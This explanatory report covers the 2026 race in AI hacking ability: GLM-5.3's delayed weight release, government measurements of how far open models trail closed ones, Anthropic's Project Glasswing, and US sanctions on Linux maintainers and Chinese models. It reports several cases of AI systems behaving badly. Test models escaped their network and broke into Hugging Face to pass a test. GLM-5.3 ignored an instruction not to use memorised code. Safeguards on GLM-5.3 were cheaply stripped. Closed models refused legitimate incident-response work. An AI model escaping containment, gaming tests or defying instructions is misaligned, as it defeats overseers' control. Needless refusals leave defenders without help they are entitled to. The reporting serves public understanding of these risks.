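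Developers have no comparable way to remove dangerous hacking ability from a model's weights. Open models trail closed ones by months, and AISI regards that gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. A developer can lengthen the gap a little by waiting to publish a finished model, as the developer of GLM-5.3 did for two weeks in 2026.

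## The staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, when there was little evidence of how such models could be misused. By 2026 two governments were measuring the hacking ability of open models, so much more is known about the model Z.ai released, but not about what the delay achieved.

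### Two weeks without the weights

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published two months earlier. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a finished model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as this training increased.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also improved by a surprising amount at building exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. This fits the earlier suspicion about gpt-oss, that a developer cannot easily teach a model to repair code without also teaching it to attack code.

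Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service from the first day, although KrASIA reported that the company limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's post dates the release to 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, gives 25 August. Z.ai is the better authority on when it made the files public, and 25 August may be the day it uploaded them.

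The licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. It applies to companies that let customers run or fine-tune models for a fee and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition exempts finished products, so a car maker with $100 billion in revenue could build the model into its dashboards without a review. It also exempts services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere, and in practice it covers a few giant cloud companies.

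As noze points out, the clause alone keeps the licence from being open source, because it makes one kind of use depend on Z.ai's permission. On the G7 scale, GLM-5.3 would therefore count as "weights available", one step below GLM-5. The clause also does little for safety. A large cloud company would probably monitor its customers anyway, a small host needs no review even if it does no monitoring, and a criminal with a rented server can ignore the licence.

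### What the delay changed

Z.ai had already worked with outside partners to search for software flaws using its models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the partners. The company claims that, after experts checked the findings and removed duplicates, the total was 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel. It rates 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Axios gives the same group a more severe rating, "critical and high".

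Only 53 of the flaws were public on 14 August. The other 2,383 were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Maintainers may have fixed some of them over the next two weeks, but that is very little time for so many projects, especially those with only one or two people. When the weights came out, anyone could therefore download a model that could probably rediscover many of the flaws before maintainers had fixed them.

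Z.ai could instead have tied the release to the repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws. The release date would then have depended on the slowest maintainers, but outsiders could have checked whether the delay had achieved its purpose. Z.ai offered to scan maintainers' public code with a GLM model, and that offer did not have to end with the delay. The scans would help most if each report came with a tested fix, since the kernel's maintainers already have more reports than they can read.

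Tests since the release show little sign of strong safeguards. In October the security company Irregular ran the official weights on 13 simulated attacks, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic found that removing the built-in refusals was cheap and easy and left most of the model's other abilities intact. Neither company compared the published weights with the version of 14 August, so Z.ai's extra work may have made changes that these tests did not detect.

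The delay also seems to have left a gap. DeepLearning.AI reported that Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a plain MIT licence before releasing those of GLM-5.3. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times. Flash also needs much less hardware. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 753 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Flash has 321 billion weights, which users can compress to half a byte each, or about 160 gigabytes in total, with some loss of quality. Anthropic later found that Flash could build working exploits too.

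Z.ai could still have kept the larger model's weights private if its partners had found something much worse than expected during the two weeks.

### Measuring the lag behind closed models

In July, before GLM-5.3 appeared, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking apart a compiled program. AISI graded 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

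GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The expert-level result is the least certain because that level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even at its release. AISI's headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

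AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The number of completed steps also does not show whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or could not follow a long plan. The networks have no defenders or security software, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's. But AISI did little to adapt its methods to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

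The open models did best on cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs help if failure is partly due to chance, but not if the model stalls every time at a step it lacks the skill to complete.

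### Kimi K3 and the limits of a low score

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the best American models.

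Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets the flawed program and the official fix, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for partial progress, and the last milestone is running any code it chooses on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, whereas the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

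On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, whereas the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so it is unclear how often Kimi K3 would succeed. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

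A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal, because ten independent runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But in a real network, an early failure could set off an alarm and end the attempt.

The comparison also leaves out safeguards against misuse. The testers had switched off the monitoring and filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but the public cannot do this. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model whose developer may block his requests and close his account.

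DeepLearning.AI took a score of zero on ExploitBench as a sign that the alarm about open models might be greater than the threat they pose. But GLM-5.3, the subject of the same article, scored much higher on that test.

### GLM-5.3 in its developer's tests and in a rival's

Z.ai published these results with the model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
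|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (short / long budget) | 29 / 39 | 36 / 70 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |
| ExploitBench, share of credit | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Much of the coverage focused on the CyberGym benchmark, where GLM-5.3 came first. It led Fable 5 by about ten tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran the test only once. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program with a known flaw, which is less demanding than finding an unknown one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article that predates the release of the weights, cites the benchmark's own paper, in which a search for unknown flaws produced 759 crashes but only nine discoveries confirmed by human review.

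The two exploit tests measure skills closer to those an attacker needs, and GLM-5.3 was well behind the closed models on both. Z.ai adjusted ExploitGym's two-hour and six-hour budgets for each model's speed, so they are not real hours. It did not list the two American models among those it had tested on ExploitGym, so their figures probably came from elsewhere. On ExploitBench, Z.ai combined the milestones from three rounds. This is a generous way to score, but it probably added only a few points, since Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 24.4% and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave it 21.4%.

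Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April, did so in 56 (13.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed on those tasks.

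Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants the US government to require tests of capable models, so it benefits if people find GLM-5.3 alarming. It also chose which of its own models to compare with GLM-5.3, and its newer Fable 5 would have shown a much wider gap between the two companies' models. But Mythos Preview is a reasonable choice for judging openness, since Anthropic had thought it too dangerous to offer to everyone.

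CAISI's July report provides a partial check, with Mythos Preview scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai later claimed for GLM-5.3. But Z.ai's customers and supporters of Anthropic's policies would both like to hear that GLM-5.3 is powerful, so agreement between the two companies is less reassuring than it would be if their interests conflicted.

Independent testers place GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind the best closed models. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once each, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

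Irregular also found a problem with tests that use open-source code. It planted flaws in public programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Sometimes this only confirmed a flaw the model had already found, but a model that has memorized the correct version can spot an alteration without identifying why it is dangerous. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so scores on such tests may exaggerate how well any of these models would search unfamiliar code.

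GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This matters to defenders as well as benchmark designers, because a security team may give such a model access to its systems and rely on it to stay within limits.

### How long defenders have to prepare

The lag depends heavily on the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a measure that covers more than hacking and shows a longer lag than AISI's short tasks.

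| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 70 tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 32-step network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's measure of general ability | Not given | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 32-step network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
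| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | About 4 months (calculated) |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber tests | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the lag shrank by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026. The results for GLM-5.3 come from different tests, so they cannot show whether the lag has shrunk further. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. One open model had apparently matched it by August, at least on ExploitBench.

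AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Once an open model catches up, anyone can search for the same flaws without a developer monitoring their use.

Most of the lag between the closed and open models can pass before any user is safer. Suppose the lag is 150 days. A maintainer waits 30 days for access to the closed model and spends 45 days searching and checking the results, and the fixes take another 20 days. That leaves 55 days for people to install them. These figures are invented, but owners of the Pixel 10 did wait at least 76 days for a kernel fix that was already available. With the same delay in this example, they would still be exposed when the open model arrived.

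Better post-training could shrink the lag. Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench in two months without training a new base model, which would have taken far more computing power. Distillation could also help developers catch up, as Amodei argues. The lag could also shrink if American companies slow their releases. Axios noted that some were doing so over security risks while Chinese developers continued at their usual pace. If a closed developer postpones a better model and gives defenders no early access, defenders lose part of their lead.

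A two-week delay like Z.ai's helps only if somebody uses the time. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping such models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and recommends securing government and company systems instead. This is sound advice for flaws that owners can repair, but it offers less to people whose old routers and phones no longer receive updates. For them, a longer delay may be the only protection available.

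### What defenders and attackers do with open models

GLM models are useful to defenders largely because they are cheap to run and can keep data private. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A bank can run it on its own machines to read code, logs or vulnerability reports that must stay inside the bank. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the bank must then handle monitoring, access control and testing itself, work that a closed provider would partly do for it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in in July, after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

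The same price and privacy also appeal to criminals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He too was talking about a competitor's product, but security researchers have made a similar argument. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, and that they would gain more from a private assistant that helps with the whole job. One person could direct several AI agents to break into different networks. If he is right, tests of exploit-building underestimate the danger, because a model can save a criminal a lot of time without discovering anything new.

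Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) argues that the marginal risk is smaller because researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. That limits what a skilled attacker gains, but the argument is weaker for unskilled attackers and for skilled ones who could search only a few programs a month by hand.

Evidence from real attacks is thin. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream said in the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that gives a model tools and instructions. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used a model with open weights. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public.

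Better-documented cases involve closed models. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used its service to run attacks. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. Nobody has comparable records for a model on a private server, so a count of known cases would make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are. Investigators can identify an open model only if they seize a machine, obtain the attackers' messages or find traces left by the software.

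## Project Glasswing, the Hugging Face attack and who gets defensive AI

The months before open models catch up help defenders only if they can use the best closed models, and the companies that own those models decide who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In July, Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in used an open-weight model because closed models refused much of the work.

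### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

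Participants received up to $100 million in credits to use the model on their own code or on open-source code. Open-source organisations received $4 million in cash. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents all this as help for maintainers who face a "tidal wave" of previously unknown flaws found with AI.

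Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have fixed both.

### What the figure of 10,000 covers

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. For example, Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. The update did not give the total number confirmed or fixed, and Anthropic explained that publishing details too early would put users at risk.

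The fuller figures come from a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The November figures below are from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| | Partners' software, 22 May | Open-source scan, 22 May | Open-source scan, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High or critical | High or critical | All |
| Found by the models | More than 10,000 | 6,202 | 37,966 |
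| Checked by people | Not given | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | Not given | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | Not given | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | Not given | 75 | 629 |

The model was better at finding flaws than at rating them. Of the 1,752 open-source findings that people had checked by May, 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. If the partners' total of 10,000 flaws also relied on the model's ratings, and those ratings were equally reliable, about 6,200 would be as serious as claimed.

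The figures in the November column cover different groups of bugs, so they don't track a single group from one stage to the next. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through this check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, so these may include false alarms. Many confirmed bugs remain unreported because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

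In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic offers a partial check on the open-source scan by publishing a fingerprint of each finding, calculated from the details, and releasing the details later. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic has not changed its description of the bug, but this does not prove that the bug is serious. Soon after the list appeared, the security company VulnCheck noticed that it omitted the only CVE named in the first Glasswing report, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The November list includes the flaw.

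### What Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing the hacking ability of several models in July 2026, with their refusals reduced, when the models escaped from an isolated test network through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had detected the break-in. To work through a log of more than 17,000 events, staff first sent material from it to closed models through the developers' services. The safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,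 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part of that work".

Staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, collect traces that would help identify the attacker, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

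GLM-5.2 was useful, but Hugging Face does not claim that it stopped the attack. According to the disclosure, the company closed the original hole, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but it does not credit the model with any of these steps. Without GLM-5.2, staff would probably have reached the same conclusions a few days later. That delay could have been harmful if the agents had taken a password that nobody had yet thought to cancel, although Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution. The estimate of the time saved comes from Hugging Face itself, whose business depends on open models.

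### The lesson for closed models

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. He called open source the fastest way to give everyone the capabilities attackers already have. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, went further and argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, though this is one user's account rather than a test.

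Hugging Face is more cautious in its disclosure. It describes the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This is a better reading of the evidence than Sacks's. GLM-5.2 helped because Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filters, and an equally capable American open-weight model would have helped in the same way. Removing the limits on closed models for everyone would also help attackers.

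A closed provider can instead relax its safeguards for customers it has checked. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the attack by admitting it to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis, but it would have had to send the attack data to another company.

Even with open weights, some defenders could not do what Hugging Face did, because they lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for an organisation with less hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 can run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. A company might buy these in advance, but a volunteer who maintains a compression library probably would not.

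### A head start for whom

The case for Glasswing is strongest for shared code. When a partner finds a flaw in the Linux kernel and the maintainers fix it, everyone who installs the update benefits. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in April, attackers could have started searching the same code that day. Small projects can also benefit without having the model, since Anthropic has sent reports to 680 open-source projects.

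But a report from Anthropic covers only what Anthropic chose to scan. That is unlikely to include a small hospital's own booking system, and the hospital's staff could not use Mythos Preview to check it themselves. Restricted access also affects competition, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got the model months before many of their rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic has an interest in selling those tools and chose its partners itself, though this does not make its choices wrong. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for such work.

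Defenders' head start was also short. Less than five months after Glasswing began, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-building. Restricting Mythos Preview was still reasonable, because releasing it openly would have given defenders no head start.

### Whether small projects can get verified access

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three, and began moving Glasswing's members into the most restricted one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

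| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious code, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government |

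Small open-source projects can use the lowest level. Anthropic lists maintainers among the individuals who may apply, and it aims to answer within two days. This level includes Anthropic's Mythos models, starting with version 5.1. Applicants need a paid account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Defense Access covers the kind of work that the safeguards blocked at Hugging Face, although Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block some permitted requests.

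The identity check is a sensible precaution after xz, where the attacker, Jia Tan, was a maintainer. It would have been an obstacle for him, but it will also exclude honest maintainers who do not want to give a company their passport. Anthropic also requires members, except some exempt organisations, to let it retain their data to watch for misuse. Hugging Face avoided having a provider retain its data by running GLM-5.2 itself. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

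OpenAI also encourages defenders to apply for its trusted-access programme, but it does not say in its account of the Hugging Face attack whether a lone volunteer would qualify.

### Finding bugs that nobody has time to fix

Access to a better model may do little for a maintainer who already has more reports than she can handle. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities of all severities and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the totals were 5,087 and 629. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average rate of fixes over that period, clearing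 the backlog would take almost four years even with no new reports.

These figures probably overstate the backlog. Some reports are false alarms, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November totals leave out many reports that turned out to be duplicates. The May totals may still have included them.

In May Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were recent. The software industry customarily allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, so more fixes were likely to follow. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 fixes were for bugs reported by May, most of those bugs would still have no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic's statement that serious bugs take two weeks on average to patch is not reassuring either, since the average leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed.

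Paid staff seem to make a large difference to patching. Companies used Claude Security, which ran on a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it, and they fixed all 271 flaws in Anthropic's example.

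Extra reports can reduce the number of fixes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a volunteer has 20 hours a month and needs one hour to check a report and four more to write a fix. If four reports arrive, she can fix all four bugs. If ten arrive and she checks them all first, she has ten hours left, enough to finish only two fixes. But if each report comes with a tested fix that also takes an hour to review, she can deal with all ten.

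She could do better than this by starting with the most serious reports, which a reliable severity rating would help her identify. Finding a bug can also help users before it is fixed, if they can switch off the affected feature. But attackers would have reason to steal a private list of thousands of unfixed bugs.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. One of the fund's three aims is patching widely used projects. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is starting with a small number of large pilot grants. The grants are credits for using Claude. Claude could produce the tested fixes a volunteer maintainer needs, but the credits will not pay her to review them. Like most maintainer funding, the grants go to organisations, so a project like xz would benefit only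 if one of those organisations chose to help it.

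## Russian Linux maintainers, Chinese AI models and the reach of state controls

Governments, like AI companies, can decide who takes part in an open project or who uses a model. In October 2024 about a dozen Russian developers lost their official roles in the Linux kernel because of US sanctions law, although they kept their copies of the code. In 2026 US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models that American companies were already running.

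### The removal of October 2024

The kernel's source includes a MAINTAINERS file that lists the people responsible for each part of the code. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman posted a patch that deleted about a dozen entries, citing only "various compliance requirements". *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024) reported that he said the developers could come back "if sufficient documentation is provided". He did not specify which law or which documents he meant. The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* reported that 11 Russians were removed and that it was unclear who had made the decision.

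Some developers asked for reasons, and others wanted the patch reversed, which Torvalds refused to do. He blamed much of the protest on Russian trolls and told anyone who had not heard of the sanctions to read the news. He added that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression.

In a private reply that The Insider published, Kroah-Hartman told a developer called WangYuli to ask his company's lawyers and said the change affected only people in the MAINTAINERS file. Kernel developers normally argue about changes on public mailing lists, and without a stated rule nobody could check whether the patch had removed the right people. For example, Nikita Travkin, who maintained drivers for Acer Aspire laptops, had an email address on a Russian domain, but that does not show who employed him.

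Within days James Bottomley, another senior kernel developer, apologised for how the project had handled the removal and summarised its legal advice. The US Treasury keeps a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. According to this advice, a developer cannot be named as a maintainer if their employer is on that list or is owned by a company on it. The "documentation" was proof that the employer was not on the list. Bottomley explained that the project had to follow American law because Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. He hoped the Treasury would not also make the project remove existing code.

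In January 2025 the Linux Foundation published general guidance on these sanctions. It distinguished publishing code for everyone from working with a sanctioned party, and warned that a two-way exchange with a sanctioned contributor, for instance to improve a patch, could violate the sanctions.

Sanctions could therefore take away a developer's official role and stop American colleagues from reviewing his work, which in practice keeps that work out of the official kernel tree. A sanctioned Russian company still had every published version of the kernel, and the licence still let it change and distribute them. But it would have to refit its own changes to each new release, because the official tree would no longer include them. The kernel also lost people who knew particular drivers well.

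Kroah-Hartman's 2021 ban on the University of Minnesota worked only because other maintainers went along with it. American maintainers cannot choose whether to follow sanctions in the same way, because the government can punish them if they don't.

### Why publication escapes export rules

Russians could still download the kernel because sanctions and export controls are separate bodies of law. The Commerce Department's export regulations require a licence to send certain technology to certain countries or people, but they mostly do not apply to software its author has made freely available to the public. One remaining exception is that people who publish source code with non-standard encryption must notify the government.

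The exemption is practical because a licence is granted for a particular recipient, and a public download has no particular recipient. It also avoids a constitutional problem, since a US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. That argument may be weaker for model weights, which are not written for people to read, as source code partly is.

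Closed models have no such exemption. An export control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order was an unpublished letter, and a second letter two weeks later exempted "certain trusted partners". Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

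In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open model weights but not yet restrict them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the first export controls on model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models because officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore have published a large model to the whole world without the licence required to send it to one foreign customer. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before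 most of its requirements were due to apply.

### From a reported ban to disclosure

Kimi K3's release revived a US plan to restrict Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against them in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The options in July 2026 included putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host.

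The New York Times reported that senior officials also discussed forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the developers. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the officials backed off "for now" after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive. The open letter of 24 July was part of that resistance. Most of what is known about the July plans comes from unnamed sources.

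On 4 August White House officials told leading American AI companies that the government's new safety framework would not subject Chinese open-weight models to testing. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls this a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted compulsory tests for both open and closed models. The exemption may change little in practice, because the programme is voluntary and a Chinese developer could have declined anyway. Government testers can also examine published weights without permission, as they did with GLM-5.2, though by then it is too late to delay the release.

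The table gives the latest reported position on each measure at the start of December.

| Measure | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| General ban, or sanctions over distillation | Officials shelved the plans in summer and had taken no such action by November |
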